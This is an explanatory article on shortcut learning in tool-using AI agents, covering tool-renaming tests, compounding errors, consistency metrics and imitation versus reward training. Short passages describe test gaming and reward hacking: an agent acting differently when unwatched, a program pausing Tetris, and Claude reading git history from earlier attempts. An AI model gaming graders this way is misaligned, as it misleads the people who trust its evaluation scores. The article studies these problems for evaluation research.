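# Shortcuts in tool-using AI agents: why they pass tests, fail when conditions change, and are hard to debug

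## How an agent can pass its tests by a shortcut

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, reading the result and then choosing the next action. Most of its actions are calls to tools, which are functions such as a web search, a database query or a command that edits a file. Developers usually test an agent on sample tasks before they release it. A high score may reflect a skill that carries over to real work, or it may reflect a shortcut, which is a rule that gives the right result in training or testing by relying on a cue that may not indicate the right answer elsewhere. The cue might be a familiar tool name, a remembered file or the position of a search result. When the cue no longer indicates the right answer, the agent fails, often without an error message.

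### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, first builds a prompt from general instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and its parameters. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and gives the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final message, which may take hundreds of calls. The prompt can outgrow the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once, so Codex replaces a long history with a shorter substitute when it passes a set length.

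The model therefore receives a tool only as text: its name, its description and whatever it has returned so far. The model's choice may depend on any of these. Earlier calls and results, whether right or wrong, stay in the prompt and affect each later choice.

A trajectory is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one attempt at a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the attempt ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Testing an agent always tests the model and the harness together, so a change to either can affect the score.

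### Where the idea of a shortcut comes from

Researchers studied shortcuts in other systems before they studied them in agents. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the word "shortcut" for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Their examples include image classifiers that recognised cows by the grass around them and failed on cows at the beach. Another system detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by a metal token that showed which hospital had taken the scan, and it did poorly on scans from new hospitals. Rats in a maze seemed to tell colours apart until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. BERT, a language model widely used at the time, beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not". In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and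 colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can get the same score by understanding its tools or by memorising their names, and they rename the tools to find out which.

### A constructed example: the refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop has an agent that handles refunds. It has tools to list a customer's orders, show an order's details and issue a refund. The agent always picks the first order on the list. In the test, 95% of customers have only one order, so the agent picks the right one. The other 5% have two, and the right one comes first half the time. The agent therefore scores 97.5% (95% plus half of 5%). After release, 40% of customers have one order and 60% have two, so its score falls to 70% (40% plus half of 60%). An agent that compares each order with the request makes occasional mistakes of other kinds and scores 97% in both settings.

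| Setting | Customers with two orders | Agent that picks the first order | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 5% | 97.5% | 97% |
| Use | 60% | 70% | 97% |

A developer who chooses by the overall test score would release the worse agent. In a test with 200 customers, the two agents' scores differ by one case. Only the ten customers with two orders can expose the flaw in the first agent's rule, so its failures have little effect on the overall score. A separate score for those customers would be about 50% for the first agent and 97% for the second. The failures also produce no error messages, because the refund tool works normally when it refunds the wrong order.

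The problem is worse if every customer in the test has only one order. The first-order rule then scores 100%, and it would also score 100% on a larger test of the same kind. Two rules that agree on every test case get the same score. Held-out cases, which neither the agent nor its builder saw during development, don't solve this if they come from the same source as the training cases, because they contain the same cues. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that learned to sort pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to use location instead of shape.

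In the refund example the shortcut gets the higher score, so anyone selecting by score will favour it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described a less obvious route, in which good and bad rules get the same score and training settles on one of them more or less by accident. They trained models repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number used to start a program's random number generator. The models did equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which probe specific behaviours. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. None of these models was an agent, but a developer who compares agents by one overall score likewise can't tell from that score whether an agent has learned a good rule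 or a bad one.

The choice of test cases can also push an agent towards a crude rule. If a web search test contains only questions where the agent should search, an agent that searches for almost everything will do well on it. Anthropic's staff encountered this problem, so they added questions that the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple.

### Four places where conditions can change

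A difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of later use is a distribution shift. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort the shifts that agents face into four groups, and the refund agent could meet all of them:

- The request changes. Customers ask for "my money back on the blue one" and give no order number.
- The tools change. A developer renames the refund tool, or keeps the name and alters what the tool does, or merges two tools into one.
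- The results change. The order list arrives in a new format or a new sequence, or comes back empty or with an error.
- The whole domain changes. The agent moves to hotel bookings, where requests, tools and results all differ but the underlying job (find the right record, check the rules, act) stays the same.

A test with changed conditions reveals a shortcut only if the change affects the cue the agent relies on. New wording would make no difference to the agent that picks the first order, since its rule ignores the wording. A new sort order might lower its score on customers with two orders from 50% to 0%, or raise it to 100% if people mostly return their latest purchase and the latest now comes first.

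An agent's mistake can affect its later steps, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture does not affect the next. Lv and colleagues write the history that each action depends on as (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), where q is the request, each a is an action and each o is its result. A wrong action at step 2 changes the result at that step, and both become part of the history for every later step. Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle, but the refund agent opens the order for a lamp because the lamp came first. The agent now reads the lamp's price, delivery date and return rules. It may correctly work out that the lamp is still within its return period, refund the correct price of the lamp and write a polite confirmation. These steps are all sound given what the agent had read. The log, which is the stored record of the trajectory, would show one poor choice near the start followed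 by several good ones. This is part of why it is difficult to identify the step responsible for a failure, a task called failure attribution.

### How small errors add up

An agent is more likely to make a mistake on a longer task. If it gets each step right with probability p and must get all t steps right, it succeeds with probability p to the power t. At 99% per step, it completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time and a 100-step task about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that the longest task an agent completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times longer.

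The formula assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents sometimes repair mistakes, so the formula can underestimate their chance of success. It can also overestimate that chance if errors become more likely as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no planning. They gave the models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running sum, one word per turn. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and more planted errors caused a larger drop. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before they answer, did not show this effect. A running sum is far simpler than most agents' work, and Sinha and colleagues call success on it necessary but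 not sufficient for long real tasks.

Even a reasoning model can do worse on the same steps because the task is longer. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of small calculations in a 24-step and a 48-step version. The first 24 steps were identical in both. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long runs. In a follow-up on the same model, most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

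The evidence is less direct for agents on realistic tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, which gives the agent a half-life like a radioactive atom's. Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that success rates by task length cannot determine which view is right. If some tasks of a given length are harder than others, a falling, constant or even rising chance of failure within each task can produce the same curve.

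A shortcut also makes the calculation unreliable. The refund agent's rule causes no errors for customers with one order, but for a customer with two orders the whole trajectory depends on one choice, so an average error rate per step doesn't describe either group.

### Repeated attempts and consistent mistakes

An agent may act differently on two attempts at the same task, so testers often run each task several times. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts, so pass@3 is 1 − (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), or about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. Pass^k is the better measure for a shop that needs its agent to work for every customer, though a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works may care more about pass@k.

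Both calculations treat the attempts as independent. If the order list for a given customer always comes back in the same sequence, the refund agent after release is right every time for 70% of customers and wrong every time for the other 30%. Its pass^3 and pass@3 are then both 70%, whereas independent attempts would give 34% and 97%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result that conditions shared by repeated attempts raise pass^k and lower pass@k, compared with independent attempts at the same average success rate. Repeated attempts often share conditions in practice. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% that independence would predict. Shortcuts are not the only possible cause, since tasks that are very easy or far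 too hard for an agent produce the same pattern.

An agent that uses a shortcut can even score higher on consistency than a sound one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate over repeated attempts, and averaging over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The refund agent would score 1, and the careful agent would score 0.88 if its errors fall at random. The paper also measures robustness separately, for instance by reordering the fields in a tool's results. A similar change to the sequence of orders would expose the first-order rule.

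Consistent behavior is some evidence that an agent's answer is correct. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require facts from more than one document. Where a model used at most two different sequences of actions across its ten runs, it was right 82% to 87% of the time. Where it used four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. Part of this gap arises because models are both more consistent and more accurate on easy questions, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the link disappeared once Mehta controlled for difficulty. Of that model's errors, 61% came on questions where it behaved consistently. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by two points at most for any model, which Mehta attributes to early wrong actions that lead to the same wrong answer each time. About 30% of the consistent "wrong" answers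 on hard questions were right but worded differently from the answer key. The study does not establish what caused the other consistent errors, and shortcuts are only one possible cause.

### Shortcuts, gaming and lack of ability

A wrong refund does not always come from a shortcut. The agent may lack the ability to match "the blue one" to an order, even with all the details in its prompt. In a shortcut failure, as Geirhos and colleagues describe it, the system has learned something and does generalise, but not in the intended direction. A developer can check for this by instructing the refund agent to compare every order with the request. If it then chooses correctly, it had the ability but was not using it. If it still fails, the cause is less clear, because training may have fixed the habit too firmly for an instruction to change it. The test may also be faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored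 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…. After Anthropic corrected such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.

An agent deliberately games a test when it chooses actions because they will pass the test. The refund agent would be gaming if it worked out that the grading program checks only whether some refund went through, and then refunded whichever order took the fewest steps. Evidence of this could be reasoning that mentions the grader, or behaviour that changes when the agent sees signs that nobody is grading. The agent that picks the first order doesn't need to know about a test, and it treats test customers and real ones alike.

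The line between shortcuts and reward hacking is not always sharp. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in the measure that rewards it, as a form of shortcut learning. Their example is a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history, a record of code changes, from earlier attempts. Programmers also read these histories for ordinary reasons, so reading one doesn't prove that the model was looking for the answer. The score was too high either way, and Anthropic advises starting every attempt from a clean environment.

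## Agents that learn the names of tools instead of what they do

Developers often make a small model a better agent by training it to copy a stronger one. The stronger model attempts a set of tasks, and the developers record its trajectories and usually keep only the successful ones. They then fine-tune (further train) the small model to produce the same messages and tool calls. This is called imitation training, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in papers.

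Suppose the tasks take place in an online shop where the agent has two actions, "search" and "click". In every recorded purchase, the word "click" appears wherever the stronger model chose an option. The small model can learn from the tool's description to use "click" to select things, or it can ignore the description and learn only that the word "click" comes next at these points. Both rules reproduce the recordings and get the same score on new purchases in the same shop.

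Gu and colleagues point out that researchers commonly use the same action names when they collect trajectories and when they test agents. In their February 2026 study, they changed the names and tried to keep everything else the same.

### The renaming test

The test's name is PIPE, short for Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation. It uses a small program that sits between the agent and its environment, which is the simulated shop, house or database where the agent works. The test runs as follows:

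1. The program replaces the action names in the agent's instructions with new names. The descriptions of what the actions do stay in place.
2. The agent calls an action by its new name.
3. The program translates the call back into the old name, and the environment carries it out as usual.
4. The program puts the new names into the result and passes it to the agent.

If the agent uses an old name, the program rejects the call and returns an error message.

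Each environment has two sets of new names. The first uses synonyms, so "search" becomes "find" and "click" becomes "press". Several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the meaning and made the task neither easier nor harder. The second uses meaningless symbols such as z1 and z2. An agent that relies on the descriptions should score about the same with the original names and both new sets.

The study covers 16 environments, six from the benchmark AgentBench and ten from the benchmark AgentGym. They include web shopping, household chores, database queries, a science laboratory and word games. For AgentBench, Gu and colleagues tested agents that other researchers had trained on its trajectories. These were three sizes of AgentLM, built on Meta's Llama 2, and Agent-FLAN, whose training data was designed to separate the format of an action from the reasoning behind it. They found no existing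 agents trained on AgentGym's trajectories, so they trained four from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. They also tested three OpenAI models without further training.

### What renaming did to the scores

AgentLM-14b scored 61.2 on AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated shop where agents are scored by how well the chosen product fits the request. It scored 4.44 when synonyms replaced the tool names and 3.08 when symbols did. The smaller and larger AgentLM models also fell from above 50 to below 3. GPT-3.5, which was not trained on these trajectories, rose from 46 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols, so the new names did not make the task harder for every model.

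Qwen3-14b, by contrast, improved from 9.61 to 88.88 with training on AgentGym's version of WebShop, and still scored 83.97 with synonyms in place of "search" and "click" and 81.82 with symbols. Most of what it had learned about shopping did not depend on those two words.

If an agent's score falls when tools are renamed, the agent may have relied on the old names, or the new names may be harder for any model to use. Comparing each trained agent with the same model before training helps distinguish these explanations. The table gives the trained model's score minus the untrained model's score under each set of names, calculated from Gu and colleagues' results. ALFWorld and SciWorld are text simulations of a household and a science laboratory, respectively.

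| Model and environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14b, WebShop | +79.3 | +74.6 | +72.1 |
| Qwen3-14b, SciWorld | +26.6 | +14.3 | +4.2 |
| Gemma3-4b, ALFWorld | +23.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8b, ALFWorld | +5.0 | −10.5 | −14.5 |

When symbols replaced the names, Qwen3-14b kept over 90% of its training gain on WebShop but only about a sixth on SciWorld. Training seemed to help Qwen3-8b slightly on ALFWorld, but with new names the trained model did worse than the untrained one. With 200 test tasks in each environment, a five-point gain could easily be chance, but a 14.5-point loss is much less likely to be. AgentLM can't be compared this way because the study has no scores for Llama 2 before the agent training.

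Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what tools do when they see many examples of a few tools, and memorise names when they must learn many tools at once. SciWorld, with 26 actions and 2,120 training trajectories, fits this explanation. So does the contrast between the two versions of WebShop. Both have the same two actions, but AgentBench supplied 351 trajectories and AgentGym 3,930. The models also differed, however. Other results fit poorly. AgentBench's KnowledgeGraph environment has seven tools and 324 trajectories, so it should be harder than AgentBench's WebShop, but the AgentLM models lost only 5 to 9 points there, against about 50 on WebShop. AgentGym's Weather environment has 19 tools and 311 trajectories, and the trained agents almost never used an old name in it. The Weather test has only 20 tasks, though, so one task changes the score by five points.

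### Agents that kept using the old names

The logs give more direct evidence than the scores. In one WebShop task, a trained agent had to find a men's dress shirt. Its instructions listed "find" and "press" as the valid actions, but it tried to "click" on an option called "delft". The program replied that "click" was invalid and that the agent should use "press". The agent then tried to "click" on the size "xx-large" and received the same reply. In ALFWorld, a trained agent tried to "go to" a desk, was told that the action was now "navigate to", and then tried to "go to" a drawer.

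Gu and colleagues counted such calls in the AgentGym environments. In SciWorld, the trained Gemma3-4b used old names an average of 13.22 times per task when the new names were synonyms and 14.27 times when they were symbols, up from 0.15 and 0.01 before training. Qwen3-14b made almost no such calls before training, but averaged 3.90 and 5.31 per task afterward. This is strong evidence that the training created the habit, because Gu and colleagues compared each model before and after training on the same tasks.

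Renaming tools with synonyms can lower an agent's score more than renaming them with symbols. On WebShop, the trained Gemma3-4b scored 85.76 with the original names, 50.57 with synonyms and 74.95 with symbols. It called tools by their old names 4.02 times per task with synonyms and 0.09 times with symbols. Perhaps a page that offers "press" looks enough like the training pages to prompt the agent to use the old names, while a page that offers "z2" does not. That can't be the whole explanation, since in SciWorld the same agent used old names about equally often with both.

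The drop in score after renaming includes mistakes other than repeating an old name. In a database task, an agent had to find the number of medals the United States had won. It used the new action name, "Reply", correctly, but answered with the column heading "Total" without querying the table, then made up further questions and answers.

### Measuring a preference for the old names

An agent that has to use new names might fail because it can't use them or because it strongly prefers the old ones. Gu and colleagues devised a second measure, Interface Reliance (IR), for which they let the agent choose. The instructions list each action under both its original name and its synonym, and both work. For each task, o is the number of calls with original names and s is the number with synonyms. Over K tasks,

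IR = exp[(1/K) × Σ ln((o + α)/(s + α))]

where α is a small constant, normally 1, that prevents division by zero. This is the geometric mean of the ratios for the separate tasks. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and a higher value means a preference for the original names. Because a model may favour whichever name comes first, the researchers run every test in both orders and average the results.

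For example, an agent might do two tasks. In the first, it makes no calls with original names and one with a synonym, so the ratio is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In the second, it makes 20 calls with original names and none with synonyms, so the ratio is (20 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 21. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 21), or about 3.24. An ordinary average would be 10.75, almost all of it from the second task. GPT-3.5 showed these two patterns in many tasks in an environment called BabyAI, because an agent that starts with one set of names tends to stay with it. The geometric mean reduces the influence of long tasks but doesn't remove it. In this example, the agent chose each set of names in one task, but the result is still above 1, which indicates a preference for the original names.

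In SciWorld, IR ranged from 2.65 to 7.69 for the trained agents and from 0.22 to 1.08 for the untrained models. In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, AgentLM-13b (evidently the model listed as 14b in the score tables) had an IR of 15.50. Gu and colleagues interpret an IR of 3 as using the original names about three times as often, but the value depends on α. AgentLM-13b's IR is 29.81 with α at 0.5 and 8.34 with α at 2, so the measure is better for comparing agents than for stating how many times more often an agent uses a name.

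It also doesn't explain the largest drop in the study, the collapse of AgentLM's score on WebShop, where AgentLM-13b has an IR of 1.00. The agent may have used both names equally when both were available. But a task with no valid calls under either name also has a ratio of (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1, so the value alone doesn't show that the agent could use the new names. A high value doesn't have to come from imitation training either. GPT-3.5 had an IR of 2.72 in a test of operating system commands, where one of the original names was "bash", a very common command-line program.

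### Checkpoints that look better and become more brittle

A developer who trains a model usually saves copies during training, called checkpoints, and releases the one with the best test score. To examine what choosing a checkpoint this way can hide, Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the data used to train AgentLM and tested it in two environments after each pass.

In the database environment, the early training passes raised the score with the original names, but both scores with changed names fell and IR rose. A developer watching only the original-name score would have seen steady progress. With further training, the scores with changed names recovered and the gap narrowed, so a developer who stopped early could have released a more brittle agent than one who trained for longer.

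The recovery was weaker in the operating system environment and appeared mainly with symbols. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the shortcut is harder to overcome when names have no meaning, but recovering mainly with symbols seems to suggest the opposite. In a separate run on SciWorld, both Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B scored well below their ordinary level with new names after each of the eight passes, so longer training does not reliably remove the shortcut. A developer can run the renamed tasks at each checkpoint, as this study did, and use all three scores to choose a model.

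### Other explanations for the drops

Some models' scores fell sharply even without training on these trajectories. GPT-5-mini scored 36.2 on AgentBench's WebShop with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.25 with symbols. On AgentGym's version, it fell from 21.9 to 6.68 with synonyms and 7.29 with symbols. It never used an old name there, so something else must have caused those failures. "Untrained" means only that Gu and colleagues gave the model no further training. Its developer may have trained it on similar tasks.

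The symbols can make the instructions harder to follow, even for an agent that reads them carefully. In TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft, the program replaced the action words wherever they occurred in the prompt. "Inventory" is an action there but also an ordinary noun, so the altered instructions described taking objects from "the z2 or the environment". *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how agents discover what tools do, found that the choice of meaningless label matters a great deal. It tested Claude Opus in the same worlds with three kinds of label, in 40 runs each. Pronounceable nonsense such as "mifkand" led the model to invent a fantasy game around the words, and random strings such as "5GOSZE6r" were hard for it to handle reliably. Single letters worked best. PIPE's labels are short, which should help, but an agent in SciWorld has to keep track of 26 of them.

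Some of the renamed words aren't tool names. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, the program changed the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", which mark the parts of the agent's reply. AgentLM-13b's IR of 15.50 therefore reflects a preference for familiar labels. In AgentGym's SQL environment, the program changed the tag "sql" at the start of a block of code. Before any agent training, Gemma3-4b used the old tag 6.91 times per task when the new tag was a synonym, perhaps because "sql" is the normal tag in the programming text that models learn from. Habits like this can therefore come from general training as well as imitation training.

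Agent-FLAN's scores often fell less than AgentLM's. Its training data may have prevented the shortcut, but Gu and colleagues call this only a correlation because they did not vary the design of those data. Agent-FLAN's scores also had little room to fall in some environments, starting at 0 on ALFWorld and 2.5 on KnowledgeGraph. On WebShop, where it started higher, its score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols.

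An earlier experiment also suggests that Agent-FLAN is not robust. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) trained their own version of it on the newer Llama 3 8B, then reworded the available actions in ALFWorld, which its training data covered. Success fell from 67.2% to 21.6% when they changed "with" to "using", and was between 27.6% and 52.2% under three other small changes. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had no such training, started at 22.4% and stayed between 17.9% and 24.6%, so the new wording itself was not much harder. Fu and colleagues also trained an agent on invented environments with many different actions, using trajectories that contained mistakes and corrections. This agent had never trained on ALFWorld, so it had no ALFWorld phrases to memorise. It scored 44.8% with the usual wording and at least that much with every rewording.

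### Later tests on newer models

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (October 2026) repeated the WebShop test with AgentLM-7B in *One Task, Many Interfaces*. Changing "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut its score from 78.9 to 5.5. They then trained the model, without new shopping demonstrations, to make the same choices when the actions had neutral names as it had made with the original names. Afterwards it scored 76.0 with "find" and "press". This is good evidence for a shortcut, because the agent could evidently still shop and only needed to learn to do so under other names.

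Before this extra training, the released model also scored 75.7 when the actions had neutral identifiers such as "function_01" and a program translated its calls. This is hard to reconcile with the score of 2.4 that Gu and colleagues reported for the same model with z1 and z2. The two setups may differ in how they present the actions or in whether an old name still works. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is more certain that AgentLM fails with synonyms than that it fails with any unfamiliar name.

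Tajdini and colleagues also gave each action a name that suggested the other action. The original and retrained models both scored zero, so the agent still followed misleading names after the extra training.

Newer models did better with neutral names. Qwen3.5-4B, released in 2026, made the correct call on 84.2% of 2,501 short requests with the original tool names and 82.0% with neutral ones. After reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards, the figures were 84.8% and 84.6%. Most of these requests need only one step, so an agent has little chance to revert to an old habit.

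A harder version of the test put names and descriptions in conflict. The researchers added a copy of the right tool, described the copy as more expensive or slower, and gave it the familiar name. The original tool got a new name, and the request asked for the cheaper or faster option. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B, an older model, scored 73.3% on the ordinary test but only 29.6% on this one. When neutral names replaced the familiar ones and the tools stayed in the same order, it scored 59.7%, so the names themselves caused much of the failure. The model had done no better before reinforcement learning, which suggests that it already favoured familiar names. Qwen3.5-4B still scored 84.8% with the familiar names.

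Without meaningful names, an agent can rely on a tool's position in the list instead, much as the refund agent does. Tajdini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with neutral names and one near-duplicate tool. It picked the right tool 70.8% of the time when that tool came before its costlier copy and 16.5% of the time when the copy came first. They address this by training on tool lists in which the names, the order and the inferior copies all vary, and by penalising the model when it gives equivalent tools different probabilities under two versions of a list. On the older model, this raised average accuracy under unfamiliar changes from 40.6% to 56.1%. Training on varied lists without the penalty reached 54.2%, so the penalty contributed little.

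The remedy also has drawbacks. The agent still needs a program that replaces real names with neutral ones while the agent works. In a longer customer-service test with a simulated shopper, Qwen3.5-4B scored 57.3 with the remedy and 66.7 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers used models of up to nine billion parameters and trained each version once. Their only imitation-trained agent was AgentLM-7B, so the experiments don't establish how strongly imitation training would make a large current model depend on its tool names.

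OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a 2026 guide to one of its large commercial coding models, recommends the company's exact file-editing tool because the model was trained on that tool's format. For tools that replace terminal commands, the guide reports the best results when names, arguments and output stay as close as possible to those of the original command. Other custom tools can work but need more tuning, and the guide suggests making a new search tool's results look different from familiar ones so that the model does not fall back into "old habits". The guide indicates that OpenAI's staff noticed an effect of tool familiarity, but it gives no scores to show how large the effect was.

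## Agents trained by imitation and by reward when the rules change

Renaming a tool doesn't change what it does, but other changes affect what the agent has to do: a familiar tool may no longer be the right one, an error message may direct the agent to a replacement, or a task may become impossible. Lv and colleagues tested such changes in a setting they call OpenAgent, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained two agents from the same model, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, and compared how well each handled the changes.

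### The sandbox and the two agents

The agents answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools, most of which convert one piece of information into another. One tool finds a place's coordinates from its name, another finds its phone number from its coordinates, and a third finds its name from its phone number. To get coordinates from a phone number, the agent must first look up the name. Other tools return districts, categories, ticket prices and distances. Each task takes one to six calls. Lv and colleagues replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings so that an agent could not answer from memory. They made 6,050 training samples and 880 test samples from separate sets of places.

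Both agents started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with seven billion parameters. One trained for 800 steps on recordings of successful solutions. The other trained for 280 steps by attempting the tasks, with this reward:

reward = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format

The reward for a correct answer was four times the reward for a correctly formatted reply. If the reward-trained agent's tool call failed, the sandbox returned a basic error code. The recordings used for imitation contained only successful calls, so the imitation-trained agent never encountered an error in training.

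The study compares every change with a closed setting. In its conference poster, *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Wu, Lv and colleagues define this as a test with the same tools and kinds of request as in training, and no errors. The changed tests have four tiers: perception (understanding requests and tools), interaction (responding to results), reasoning (planning the calls) and internalisation (recognising an impossible task, or applying a known method to a new subject). The table gives the closed-setting scores, derived from the study's detailed results, and those for one test from each of the first three tiers.

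| Test | Untrained model | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed setting | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Familiar price tool no longer gives prices | 20.6% | 40.8% | 64.3% |
| Price tool's error names a replacement | 23.2% | 48.9% | 88.5% |
| Order of tools reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

The second and third rows concern the tool for adult ticket prices. Many of the 880 tasks don't need it, so an agent can fail every task that does and still score well above zero.

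### A familiar tool that no longer does the job

For the perception test, Lv and colleagues kept the tool name "get_adult_cost_by_name" but now described the tool as calculating only a service fee. A new tool, "fetch_grownup_price_using_name", gave the ticket price. The imitation-trained agent's score fell by half, to 40.8%. The reward-trained agent's score fell less, from 91.4% to 64.3%. Making the same kind of change to the coordinates and distance tools lowered both agents' scores somewhat less.

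Most of this loss came from leaving the old name on the list, and little came from the new name being unfamiliar. In a separate test, more like PIPE's renaming, the new name replaced the old one, and the imitation-trained agent scored 78.5%. The imitation-trained agent's rate of calls to the old tool was 23.4%, compared with 4.8% for the reward-trained agent and 1.6% for the untrained model. This suggests that training created the habit, although the untrained model solved so few tasks that it may just have looked up fewer prices.

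An agent can misuse a tool even after reading its new description. In one log, the distance tool was described as returning only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing connections. The agent wrote that it would use this distance because it had no locations for the two places. It then called the tool and gave the result as its answer.

In Lv and colleagues' results for the price tool, the imitation-trained agent's score in the trap rose from 21.1% after 200 steps to 40.8% after 800, or from about a third of its closed-setting score to about half. This differs from their conclusion that imitation-trained agents become more brittle as training continues. Early training did most of the harm and later training undid part of it, much as in one of Gu and colleagues' experiments with checkpoints. The reward-trained agent comes closer to the pattern Lv and colleagues describe,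 since its score in the trap fell from 82% of its closed-setting score at step 40 to 70% at step 280, though it still answered more of these tasks correctly at the end than at the start.

### An error message that names another tool

In the interaction test, the first call to a tool fails and the error message tells the agent which tool to use instead. Lv and colleagues also ran versions in which the tool returned nothing, or an error with no advice. A second tool could do the same job in each case. These are the scores for the price tool:

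| What the price tool returns | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A normal result | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| Nothing | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| An error | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| An error that names a replacement | 48.9% | 88.5% |

The imitation-trained agent did almost equally badly whether the message was empty, unhelpful or contained the solution. The reward-trained agent also did badly without advice, but recovered completely with it. The number of calls is consistent with this, because following the advice takes one extra call. The reward-trained agent's average rose from 2.69 calls per task to 3.18, while the imitation-trained agent's rose only from 2.88 to 2.94, so it usually carried on without the missing price.

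The untrained model was good at switching tools after a failed call, but it lost much of this ability in imitation training. Lv and colleagues score switching as e^(−(n−1)), where n is the number of invalid attempts, so an agent that switches after one failed call scores 1. The untrained model scored between 0.72 and 1.00 depending on the tool, and the imitation-trained agent scored between 0.12 and 0.32. Repeated calls can't explain averages this low, because the number of calls hardly rose. The study presumably gives a zero when an agent never tries another tool.

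Lv and colleagues say the imitation-trained agent treats feedback as confirmation that its call succeeded. In some of their logs, though, the agent mentions the change and then fails to act on it correctly. In one, the distance tool returned a message that it now required "mode=3". The reward-trained agent repeated the call with that value. The imitation-trained agent correctly reported that the mode had changed to 3, but then invented a meaning for the change and looked up a phone number. In another test, the ticket tool's discount factor changed to 0.1, and the imitation-trained agent had to recover the original price from a discounted price of 18.8. It wrote "18.8 / 0.1 = 94.0". The correct result is 188, and 94 is what a factor of 0.2, the training value for child tickets, would give.

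The researchers hypothesize that the agent fails because every result in the recordings confirms that the preceding call worked, so it can learn to continue the usual sequence whatever the result contains. Their remedy, described below, is a partial test of this. When they added recordings with unexpected messages and corrected calls, most of the failure disappeared.

That result also makes it harder to credit reinforcement learning itself for the reward-trained agent's success. Of the two agents, only the reward-trained one saw error codes during training. The study has no reward-trained agent that never saw an error, so it can't separate the effect of reward training from that of practice with failed calls.

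### A reversed order of tools

On the reasoning test, the imitation-trained agent scored 39.7% and the reward-trained agent 43.6%, both slightly under half their closed-setting scores. In training, finding a place's phone number from its name took two calls, one to get the coordinates from the name and one to get the phone number from the coordinates. For the test, Lv and colleagues reversed these links and updated the tool descriptions, so the name led directly to the phone number, and the agent needed the phone number to get the coordinates.

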